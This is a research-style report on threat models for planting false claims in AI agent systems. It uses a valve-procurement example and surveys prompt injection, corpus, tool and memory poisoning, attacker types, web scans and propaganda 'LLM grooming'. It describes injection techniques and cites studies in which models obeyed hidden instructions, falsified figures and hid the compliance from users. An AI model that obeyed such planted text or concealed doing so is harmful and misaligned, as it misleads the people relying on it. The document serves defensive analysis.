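# Threat models for misinformation injection against AI agent systems

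## How an agent system takes in information, and how false information gets in

Misinformation injection means deliberately placing a false claim where an AI agent system will read it, in order to change the system's output. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can call outside programs, search documents and send messages. An agent system is one or more agents together with their prompts, memory, document stores and tools. Its output depends heavily on text written by other people, some of whom may have reason to mislead it. A threat model for such a system is a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what access they have, what they want and how they could get it.

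A manufacturer might use an agent system to buy high-pressure valves. A planning agent divides up the work. A web agent searches suppliers' sites and trade pages. A documents agent searches the company's shared knowledge base, which holds data sheets, certificates and old test reports. A data agent calls a supplier-rating tool run by an outside company. A writing agent turns the findings into a recommendation, which a human buyer approves or rejects. The system also keeps notes in memory for later purchases. In this example, the valve is for a line that runs at 300 bar. Supplier B's valve is certified for only 250 bar, but someone wants the system to report 400 bar.

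This layout is common. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* on a system with the same layout, in which a planning agent splits the task, several agents exchange messages over multiple rounds, and a final agent writes the answer.

### What reaches the model

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Everything else an agent does comes from software wrapped around the model, which *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop. The software keeps a context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. At the start, the context holds only the system prompt, in which the developer sets out how the agent should behave and which tools it has. The software adds the user's request and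 sends the whole context to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the context back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

A tool is any outside program or data service that an agent can call, and the tool provider is the person or company that writes, hosts or maintains it. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing tools to agents and returning their results, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The application that contains the model is the host, and it runs clients, each of which communicates with a server (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). In the valve example, the purchasing system is the host and the rating company runs the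 server. MCP sets the format of the exchange, but the accuracy of the rating depends on the rating company.

Documents reach the agent through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents when a question is asked and uses them to help answer it. They come from a collection called the corpus, which may be a private knowledge base or the open web. In the usual method, outlined in *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a program called a retriever converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks for passages in the corpus with nearby numbers, and adds those passages to the context. Passages are near the question when they are about the same subject, whether or not they are accurate. A data sheet with the wrong pressure is as near to the question "what pressure can supplier B's valve take?" as one with the right pressure, and it may be nearer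 if someone wrote it with that question in mind.

Memory is the set of notes that an agent system keeps from one session to the next. The system usually writes these notes itself, but a false figure that gets into them will be in the context when the next purchase begins. Messages between agents work in much the same way, because what the documents agent sends becomes input for the writing agent.

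After a few turns, the data agent's context contains the developer's rules, the buyer's request, and a tool description and a rating that both came from an outside company. The model receives all of this as one text, although it comes from at least three parties with very different standing.

### Why the model cannot tell an order from a fact

Older software had a similar problem, which has largely been solved. For years, attackers typed commands in SQL, the language used to control databases, into web forms that expected a name or an address. Parameterised queries fixed this by guaranteeing that the database never runs a user's input as a command. David C warns against expecting the same remedy for language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database processes commands and data differently, whereas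 a language model processes everything as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one from all those before it. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

The candidate's trick is a prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. The injection is direct if a user types it and indirect if it arrives in other content, such as the CV.

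Developers try to teach models which sources have more authority. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) sets out the usual ranking: the system prompt comes first, then the user, then third-party content. Third-party content may supply information and guidance for the task, but instructions inside it cannot by themselves authorise a departure from the task. This training helps, but according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), current models still do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and researchers have tested the trained rankings mainly on standalone models rather than deployed agents.

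Even if the training worked perfectly and no model ever again took an order from a document, the valve buyer would still have a problem. The ranking still lets models use documents as a source of information, so a false pressure figure in a data sheet can mislead a model without containing any instruction.

### Which false claims count

Researchers disagree about what misinformation means in this setting. Li and colleagues define it as content that contradicts the factual knowledge a model stored in its parameters during training. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, use the broader and more common sense of false or misleading information, regardless of intent. Misinformation injection, however, is intentional. Only the broader sense covers false claims about private or recent facts that a model cannot check against what it learned in training.

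The narrower definition is useful in experiments because it limits the test claims to ones the model is able to reject, so a failure to reject them is informative. But it fits business use badly. A planted claim that steel melts at 100 °C contradicts much of what the model learned in training, and an agent that stops to check has a fair chance of catching it. A planted claim that supplier B's valve has a certificate for 400 bar is harder to catch, because that is an ordinary rating and the genuine certificate was probably not in the training data. Companies add retrieval and tools to a model because it lacks their prices, stock levels, contract terms and certificates. Li and colleagues' definition therefore leaves out most of the facts that decide a purchase.

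That definition also fails when the model's knowledge is out of date. If a certifier withdrew a certificate after training ended, the true statement contradicts what the model learned and the obsolete one agrees with it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that time-sensitive information from outside sources will need more elaborate defences than theirs.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) provides indirect evidence that checkability matters. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked each model whether to include the document in a summary for the user. The attack success rate, the proportion of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal (here, only getting into the summary), averaged 75% for health claims and 99.5% for fake charities. Claude Sonnet 4 included none of the ten health documents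 and all ten charity documents. The difference may be because models know a good deal about medicine, while a newly invented charity does not appear in their training data. Schlichtkrull did not test that explanation, and false legal claims, which one might expect a model to recognise, got through 97.7% of the time. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a threat model that adopted the narrower definition would not cover the planted valve rating, so the broader definition is the one to use.

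### Where the attacker writes, and what the text does

Attacks differ in where the attacker puts the text (a prompt, the corpus, or a tool's output) and in whether that text contains an instruction or only a false claim. These two distinctions are easy to confuse.

Common names for these attacks don't consistently separate where false information enters a system from what it contains. Li and colleagues compare three attacks that they call prompt injection, RAG poisoning and tool injection. All three carry plausible but fallacious arguments, and they differ only in whether the arguments are placed in one agent's system prompt, the shared document store, or one agent's tool module. Their "prompt injection" need not contain an instruction, though most security writing uses the term for attacks that do. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, a classification by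 Google DeepMind researchers has separate classes for hidden instructions, content that distorts an agent's conclusions, and poisoned documents in a knowledge base. A poisoned document containing a hidden instruction seems to belong to two of these classes.

Schlichtkrull separates the questions in a grid that crosses direct and indirect attacks with instructions and data. His example is a website that sells airline tickets for £100. One version of the page includes an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. Another promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If that promise is false, an agent looking for the cheapest ticket may well buy there, even though the page contains no instruction. Schlichtkrull calls this an attack by content. We get six cases if we divide his indirect column by place and apply it to the valves.

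| Where the attacker writes | The text gives an order | The text only asserts something false |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An employee with no say over suppliers types into the purchase request an order to report supplier B's valve at 400 bar | The same employee types, as background, that supplier B's valve has a 400-bar certificate |
| Corpus | A planted data sheet gives 400 bar and also contains an order to disregard every other data sheet | A planted data sheet gives 400 bar |
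| Tool | The rating tool's reply contains an order to recommend supplier B | The rating tool returns 400 in the field for certified pressure |

Both cells in the corpus row are examples of corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering documents so that the system fetches false ones and relies on them. The left cell is also an indirect prompt injection. An attacker has good reason to combine an injected order with a false figure, because the order can remove the genuine certificate that would otherwise contradict the figure.

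An injected instruction can also make an agent state something false without causing any other harmful action. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a user asks for a summary of an invoice for $500, and an injected instruction makes the agent report $50. The agent still writes a summary, as it was asked to, and a monitor that checks only which tools an agent calls, and in what order, cannot verify the amount.

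A bare assertion is even harder to notice. Choi and colleagues explain that an agent that falls for injected data still carries out the user's task, but with the attacker's data, whereas an agent that falls for an injected instruction carries out the attacker's task. The false data may be about where a text came from. For example, part of an email may pass for a separate message from a trusted sender. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) study language models that examine seized computers for investigators. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, they point out that defences that look for instructions miss corrupted claims because these contain no instructions.

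An assertion works only if the model accepts it. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. Those models could examine the code itself, however. The documents agent cannot pressure-test the valve, so it can only check a claim against other documents.

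### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for the valve system has to cover what is to be protected, the attacker, the attacker's access, knowledge and goal, and the harm the attack could cause.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several things worth protecting, including the sensitive data an agent can reach, the passwords and keys it holds, the machines it runs on, and the integrity of its behaviour. The integrity of its behaviour matters most for misinformation injection. The manufacturer needs to protect the correctness of the recommendation and the buyer's ability to see what it is based on.

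The attacker might be anyone who gains from a sale by supplier B, or who can write where the agents read. It is more useful to identify what an attacker can access, because the operator can find that out by inspection. Access depends on entry points, which are places where someone outside the operator's control can put text or data that an agent will read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that indirect injection requires no access to the conversation between user and agent, only the ability to place content in a web page, email, document, database record or tool response that the agent will come across. The survey also records whether an attack works once or persists. A false page that the web agent reads once is a different threat from a false data sheet that stays in the knowledge base for two years, even though both may contain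 the same sentence.

Knowledge means what the attacker knows about the system. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows only that an examination may happen, one who knows what type of system will do it, and one who knows the product, its prompts and its workflow. They also warn that the vendor of an off-the-shelf system ships the same prompts to every customer, so an attacker who guesses the product correctly can study a copy, at least until the next release changes the prompts. An attacker who plants a bare assertion may need to know very little about the system, as long as they know that people who buy valves look up the certified pressure.

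A threat model needs separate entries for the attacker's goal and the harm, because the two can differ. Whoever planted the figure may only want to make a sale, but the harm, a 250-bar valve in a 300-bar line, is just as serious if it was unintended.

The human buyer could still catch the false figure before it causes that harm, but may read only the writing agent's report and never open the data sheet. People also tend to check an automated result less closely than their own work, which is called automation bias. Breitinger and colleagues did not measure this bias, but their scoring allows for it. They count an error that an attacker induces as a success unless the model gives a warning specific enough to point the examiner to the error. By that standard, advising the buyer to verify all technical data would be too general, while a note that the 400-bar figure rests on a single data sheet,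 which an unknown account uploaded last week, would be specific enough. To write such a note, the system needs provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and who could have changed it.

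## Who would plant false information, and what access each attacker has

An operator can find a system's entry points by inspecting it, but has to judge who would use them. Six kinds of attacker are plausible for the valve system: malicious users, insiders, tool providers, companies promoting themselves or attacking a rival, fraudsters, and state propaganda networks. They differ in what they want, where they can write, what they know about the system, and what resources an attempt takes. They also differ in how long they can wait and how much they would lose if someone traced the false claim to them.

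Writing the false text is no longer much of an obstacle for any of these attackers, and the harder part is getting it in front of the right agent. Wei and colleagues note that language models have made fluent, authoritative-looking misinformation easier to produce, and that people can also use models to translate it or to reword it so that detectors miss it. Writing a convincing fake data sheet for a valve might once have required someone who knew about valves.

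### Malicious users

A user who types a false claim into a system usually just gets a worse answer. Suppose a maintenance engineer asks the purchasing system for a valve and falsely says that supplier B's valve has a 400-bar certificate. The engineer gets a wrong recommendation, but the false claim harms no one else if the system discards the session and nobody else acts on the answer.

False information from one user's session can harm other people only if the system shares something between users, most directly its memory. After the engineer's session, for example, the valve system might store a note that supplier B's valve has a certificate for 400 bar. If all buyers share one memory, that note can mislead a buyer at another plant months later who never saw the original request. If each user has a separate memory, the note can reappear only in the engineer's own sessions.

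Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used an indirect prompt injection to insert instructions into the long-term memory of an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service (*When AI Remembers Too Much*). The instructions arrived in outside content rather than being typed by a user, so the experiment covers only part of what the engineer would need to do.

If the documents agent searches old maintenance tickets, the engineer can also plant false information there by closing a ticket with the remark that supplier B's valve ran at 400 bar for a month without trouble. The remark then looks like a record of experience, and the agent will fetch it for anyone who asks about that valve.

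Feedback works more slowly. Many operators collect ratings and corrections from users, and some use them to adjust prompts or retrain models. An engineer who keeps marking "250 bar" as wrong could shift later answers towards 400, but one person's votes may have little effect among thousands, and the engineer cannot tell when any effect will appear.

The simplest route is a shared knowledge base to which any user can upload documents. An operator who assumes users only ask questions misses this entry point.

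A system that stores nothing may still share its answers with other people. In the valve example, one employee requests a recommendation and a buyer approves it, so the buyer reads a report that may contain the first employee's false figure. To decide whether to include malicious users in the threat model, the operator should list everything the system stores or passes on after a session and who reads it next.

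Malicious users typically know only what the interface shows them, but they can ask many questions and study the answers with very little effort. An employee whose account carries a real name has more reason to fear exposure than a customer of a public chatbot, who may be anonymous.

### Insiders

Insiders have more write access than ordinary users because of their jobs. They might upload certificates, edit the agents' system prompts or connect new tools. An insider might plant false information because they are taking a commission from supplier B, or because they chose supplier B years ago and don't want anyone to reopen the decision.

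Li and colleagues compared three attacks. The one on an agent's system prompt needs this kind of access, because only people at the manufacturer or its software vendor should be able to edit it. Their attack on the shared document store needs only permission to upload, which far more employees are likely to have.

An insider may know which documents the agents rely on and whether the buyer ever opens them. The attack takes almost no effort, since the job already provides the access, and an insider can wait for a purchase that matters. But insiders have a lot to lose, because their employer knows who they are and an upload log may connect them to the file.

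This gives an insider a reason to prefer a bare false claim to an injected instruction. An insider who changes 250 to 400 in one field of a data sheet can plausibly call it a typing error, but that excuse would not explain a hidden instruction to disregard every other data sheet. Shared accounts reduce the insider's risk further, because the log then shows only that one of several people uploaded the file.

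Some outsiders have similar access. If the manufacturer lets suppliers upload their own data sheets through a portal, supplier B can write directly to the knowledge base.

### Tool providers

The rating company writes its tool's description and every reply, so it can give the data agent any figure it likes. It also sees the queries, which may reveal who is buying and what they need. A threat model should have three entries for this tool, because a false figure of 400 could come from a dishonest company, an intruder in an honest company's systems, or bad data that an honest company passes on.

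A dishonest company might sell better ratings to suppliers. Each false answer costs it nothing, and it can continue for years, giving correct figures to customers who seem likely to check and false ones to the rest. It is mainly deterred by fear of exposure, because its customers are paying for accuracy. That deterrent is much weaker for an unknown developer offering a free tool, and researchers have already found malicious MCP servers in circulation.

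An intruder might steal an honest company's password or secretly change its code. The tool's name, address and contract stay the same, so the company will still pass the manufacturer's checks. Breaking in takes more skill than editing a web page, and the intruder may lose access as soon as the company notices. An intruder therefore has reason to aim for one valuable purchase rather than a slow campaign. An anonymous intruder may lose little beyond that access if the attack is exposed.

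An attacker can supply bad data without breaking into anything. Suppose the company copies certified pressures from suppliers' websites and calculates its ratings from customer reviews. If Supplier B changes the figure on its own site to 400, the tool, working as designed, returns 400. Supplier B only needs to know where the company gets its data, which the company may well advertise. Supplier B could also raise its rating with fake reviews. Wei and colleagues describe research on a similar trick, in which attackers manipulate shares and reposts to make false news look popular and credible to the programs meant to detect it.

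Even if the manufacturer has confirmed that the company is honest, it is still exposed to intruders, and good security at the company doesn't prevent copied errors. The manufacturer also needs to know what each rating is based on and who can change that data.

### Companies promoting themselves or attacking a rival

Supplier B wants to sell valves and already owns a website that the web agent is likely to read. It can change a figure there in minutes and leave it up for years until a buyer's agent reads the page. The supplier needs almost no knowledge of the purchasing system.

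A competitor might plant false information to harm a rival. For example, supplier A might falsely claim that supplier B's certificate has lapsed, probably on a forum or review site where supplier A's name does not appear.

Established companies have reason to fear exposure. Customers, regulators and rivals can all read a false pressure rating on a supplier's own site, and a customer who relied on it might sue. A company may therefore prefer vague praise that nobody can disprove, or text that human visitors never see. Microsoft has also found companies using promotional prompts to get themselves into AI assistants' memories. Most available evidence about hidden promotional text comes from large scans of web pages.

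### Injected instructions on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers first looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Many of these pages were harmless articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used the Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage. People then reviewed the results.

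Google found injections that were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, instructions meant to improve summaries, and attempts to make AI assistants promote one business over others. A small number aimed to steal data, and some tried to delete files. Most were unsophisticated. When Google repeated the scan on different snapshots, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not say how many pages were in that category, so the rise could be from a very small base.

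Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They found 27,860 matches and, after a partly manual review, confirmed 12,075 as real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

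Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had put on a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions. This last group is the open web's equivalent of the malicious user whose text reaches other people.

To learn more about what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers. They then sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose, and an injection could have more than one.

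| Purpose of the injection | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secret data | 13 | 10 |

The fifth row matters most for misinformation. It includes 1,040 injections that promote content or products, 502 that demand positive reviews and 48 that promote job candidates. Fewer people are doing this than there are injections, because one site can repeat the same text on hundreds of pages. A single site accounts for 541 injections that declare the page to be the authoritative source on its topic and order the model not to trust any other.

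These attackers can be patient. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages that had a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. A snapshot is more likely to catch a long-lived injection than a brief one, so the typical injection probably doesn't last as long as this figure suggests.

Few of the injections worked. Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, supplying each page in four formats. When the page was plain text, models followed the injection instead of summarising 3.9% of the time, and the rate reached 8% for small models. In the other formats it was between 0.2% and 1.1%, partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. In six cases, a model recognised the injection but still followed it. The researchers tested only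 summarising, and most of the sampled injections presumably weren't meant to plant a false claim, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a well-aimed one would succeed.

Both scans also leave out much of the web. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media. The researchers searched for known phrases in text, so they could miss unfamiliar wording, languages other than English and instructions inside images. They could also miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Forcepoint, a security company, published similar findings in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint reported ten live injections, but it had searched for trigger phrases much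 like Google's.

The scans' most serious omission is plain false statements. A page that falsely gives supplier B's certified pressure as 400 bar contains no instruction and matches none of the 3,963 phrases. Searching for more phrases would not help, because a program can recognise an order to ignore previous instructions from its wording, but can recognise a false pressure rating only by comparing it with the true one. The scans therefore give a minimum for injected instructions and no estimate for false claims, which might be much more common. For supplier B, publishing a false claim is also easier than injecting an instruction.

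### Fraudsters

A fraudster wants a payment and doesn't expect to deal with the victim again. For the valve buyer, this might be someone who copies supplier B's website, adds a forged certificate and takes orders for valves that don't exist. Fraudsters can write to any site they can register or break into. They know little about any particular system and don't need to, because they can try the same page on every agent that visits. They have to work quickly, since a browser or search engine may block the site within weeks. If they are exposed, they lose a web address, which they can replace for a few dollars.

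Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes 12 live cases of indirect prompt injection, several of them fraudulent. One page advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained hidden instructions for AI ad checkers to approve the page. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on one page, where the attackers had labelled their hiding methods in the code. Other pages tried to make an agent buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

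Another case is closer to plain misinformation. A phishing site imitating a betting company claimed, in footer text visible to anyone who scrolled down, to be the official site and the only trusted one. Unit 42 counts this as a prompt injection, but a model that simply believed the claim would do what the fraudster wanted.

In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of attacker aims were to produce irrelevant output and 9.5% were to get past automated content checks. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an advertisement checker in use. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against these attacks, which is a reason to give more weight to the individual cases than to the article's claim that attackers are now using the technique as a weapon.

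### State propaganda networks

Political falsehoods are the best studied of the plain false claims in AI systems' answers. Fact-checkers had already debunked many of them, so researchers could test whether chatbots repeated them.

Most of the research concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian material. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that it has over 190 sites. According to a text in the AI Incident Database, the network targets 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network collects its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing them itself.

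Few people read the network's sites. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence chatbots rather than people. This tactic, which researchers call LLM grooming, means publishing so much material that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search.

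In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had distributed. About one in three responses repeated the false claims, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. From Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). A NewsGuard prompt asking whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social produced no references to Pravda sites (see their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, 2025).

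Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources, explain the references that did appear. On their account, a chatbot cites a Pravda site because hardly anyone else has written about the question, and the millions of other Pravda articles make little difference.

Studies from 2026 report very different rates, but most of the difference may come from the choice of questions. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years. Chatbots cited the network in response to only two of the journalists' 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

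In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of another source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under EU sanctions (Euronews, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). Demos tested five models on 50 of the foundation's claims in English, French and German, and analysed about 3,000 answers (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). The models rejected the false claims in 52% of answers. In 16.6% they used the foundation's material in ways that could spread it, such as repeating it uncritically, and in another 30.9% they discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was sanctioned. lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, which gives these figures, also reports OpenAI's objection that its tested model was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

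The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so these rates do not describe chatbots' answers in general.

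These results fit the data-void explanation better than the idea that volume alone sways chatbots on every subject, but they don't show that the planting is harmless or accidental. GDI argues that an adversary can create a data void as well as exploit one, for example by inventing an event that reputable outlets have no reason to cover. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Information gaps and manipulation are therefore compatible explanations, since manipulators may seek out gaps.

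Some false claims also reach chatbots without anyone aiming them there. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes deliberate grooming from stories that a Russian operation known as Storm-1516 passes through so many outlets that they end up in search results. These stories may not count as misinformation injection, because they may have been meant only for human readers. But they enter an agent's context in the same way, so an operator can plan for them without first determining the intent behind them.

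The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, excluded the Pravda network's sites from its training data. This reduces the network's influence on the model's knowledge, but an agent that searches the web can still fetch the same articles when answering a question.

A state network can spend more than any of the other attackers and keep going for years. Exposure seems to do little to deter it. NDR found the German Pravda site still publishing about 100 articles a day in June 2026, more than two years after VIGINUM exposed the network. The operators of a state network probably know how search engines and chatbots work in general, but have no reason to study one manufacturer's purchasing system. They are also unlikely to care about valves, unless a purchase involves sanctions or a politically sensitive supplier.

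The dispute affects who could deceive the valve buyer. Planting a claim would take a state's resources if volume were what mattered, but one page may be enough if gaps matter more and nobody else has answered the question. Very few websites are likely to discuss the certified pressure of supplier B's valve, so the supplier may be able to exploit this data void with a single false figure.

### Attackers and entry points

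In the table below, "observed" means someone has found such text outside a test, whether or not it changed an agent's output. "Demonstrated" means researchers have tested an attack that needs only the access this attacker would have. "Argued" means the pairing rests on reasoning about access, although someone may well have tried it. Web pages count as part of the corpus.

| Attacker | Prompt | Corpus | Tool |
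|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Demonstrated in part: Unit 42 planted text in an agent's memory, but through outside content | Observed: Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in comments on public pages | Argued: false reviews that a tool provider collects |
| Insider | Demonstrated: Li and colleagues put false arguments in a system prompt | Demonstrated: Li and colleagues put them in a shared document store | Demonstrated: Li and colleagues put them in a tool module, which an insider could do with an in-house tool |
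| Tool provider, or an intruder in its systems | Argued: a user copies a false rating into a later request | Argued: the system saves false ratings in the knowledge base | Demonstrated: the same test by Li and colleagues; malicious MCP servers also exist |
| Self-promoting company or competitor | Observed: Microsoft found promotional prompts aimed at assistants' memories | Observed for instructions, by Khodayari and colleagues; demonstrated for bare false claims, by Schlichtkrull | Argued: a false figure on a website that a tool provider copies |
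| Fraudster | Argued: a victim pastes the fraudster's text into a request | Observed: Unit 42 found scam pages with instructions for AI systems | Argued: invented reviews of a fake supplier |
| State propaganda network | Argued: a user pastes in an article that the network published | Observed: chatbots have cited Pravda sites | Argued: a news service passes on the network's articles |

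## Prompt injection as a way to plant a false claim

For a prompt injection to give the valve buyer a false figure, the attacker's text must reach an agent's context, and the model must treat it as an instruction. The instruction must then make the model state or store something false, and the falsehood must survive until the buyer reads it. Most published success rates come from tests that start with the text already in the context, so they don't account for the chance that it never gets there.

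*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023). The second of these papers, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, demonstrated indirect injection against real applications built on language models. It described four delivery methods, which Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) summarise in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*. All four could work against the valve system. An attacker can leave instructions where a model will retrieve them, such as in a web page's source code, or send them to an automated system, such as a program that summarises incoming email. The attacker can also trick a person into giving the instructions to a model, or use a short injection that makes the model fetch a longer one.

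### From planted text to a false report

Suppose supplier B uploads a data sheet through the manufacturer's supplier portal. The visible text correctly gives 250 bar. The sheet also contains an instruction, in white text on the white background, for any AI system to report 400 bar and leave out documents that give another figure.

The order reaches the context only if the documents agent fetches the part of the file that contains it. Retrieval systems usually store a long document as short passages, so supplier B would put the order right beside the pressure rating. People won't see white text, but the agent will probably receive it, because text-extraction software generally ignores colour.

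The model then has to treat the sentence as an order instead of as part of a data sheet. Attackers improve their chances by imitating sources that the model obeys. Dziemian and colleagues studied about 272,000 attempts from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan and sorted them into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, which worked in 4.3% of 13,878 uses, imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model seems to have already decided to comply. Others imitate the formatting that separates messages, or present the whole conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. One contestant's simulation template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter has since warned that attackers are using long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent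 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

A model that follows an injected instruction may write 400 instead of 250, but it can also mislead by omission. In one contest scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user wrongly concludes that nothing is urgent, even though every sentence in the summary can be true.

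The false report still has to get past the other agents and the buyer, and the model may spoil the attack by mentioning the strange instruction. In most contest scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model performed the harmful action and its visible reply gave no sign of it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action, its reply gave no sign of it about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who only wants a false pressure rating has less to hide, because the buyer expects the report to include a pressure rating.

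### Instructions typed by a user

An employee who types an instruction into the purchase request can be sure that it reaches the model's context. Employees are entitled to give the system some instructions, so the instruction counts as an injection only if it goes beyond what that employee may decide. For instance, a maintenance engineer may ask for a 300-bar valve but may not decide which certified pressure the buyer sees. The model cannot work out that limit from the request alone, so the developer has to state it in the system prompt or, more reliably, make the system take certified pressures from a source that a request cannot change.

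An attacker who types prompts directly can read each answer and try again. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, which used roughly 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over several turns. Success rates rose from the low single digits for single messages to between 11% and 16% for multi-turn attacks against Claude models, and to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4. Against Gemini 3 Pro, they rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova models did better against the longer attacks, so single-message tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's vulnerability to an attacker who adapts.

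Cisco's attackers were trying to overcome refusals, but an agent has no obvious reason to refuse to write down a pressure rating. The results are therefore better evidence that persistence helps attackers than of how often a typed order would produce a false claim.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Scans of the open web have found thousands of planted instructions, but they cannot show how an agent responds to one in a supplier's quotation. Watson and colleagues tested something close to this by giving five models six industrial tasks, including extracting data from vendors' quotations, classifying hazards from safety data sheets and writing quality-control reports. They either hid an instruction at a random place in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt.

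Some of the injected instructions told the model to replace a true fact with a false one. Others told it to override its original instructions, leave information out, break the required format or leak data. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the injections succeeded. Instructions to falsify a fact had the highest success rate in every task, from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. The success rate for instructions to leave information out varied most, from 27% in predictive maintenance to 78% in quality control.

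Differences within a single model are more informative than these averages. Claude Sonnet never obeyed an override instruction but wrote the false fact in 45% of trials. GPT-4o obeyed 30% of override instructions and 100% of falsification instructions. The paper calls the Claude model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in another.

Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsifying instruction looks more like ordinary work than an obvious attack such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. A note that a figure is wrong and needs changing resembles a correction that a colleague might make. Models sometimes catch these notes. In one procurement run, Claude Sonnet found an instruction to change a price to $0.01, kept the quoted total of $11,040 and reported a suspected injection.

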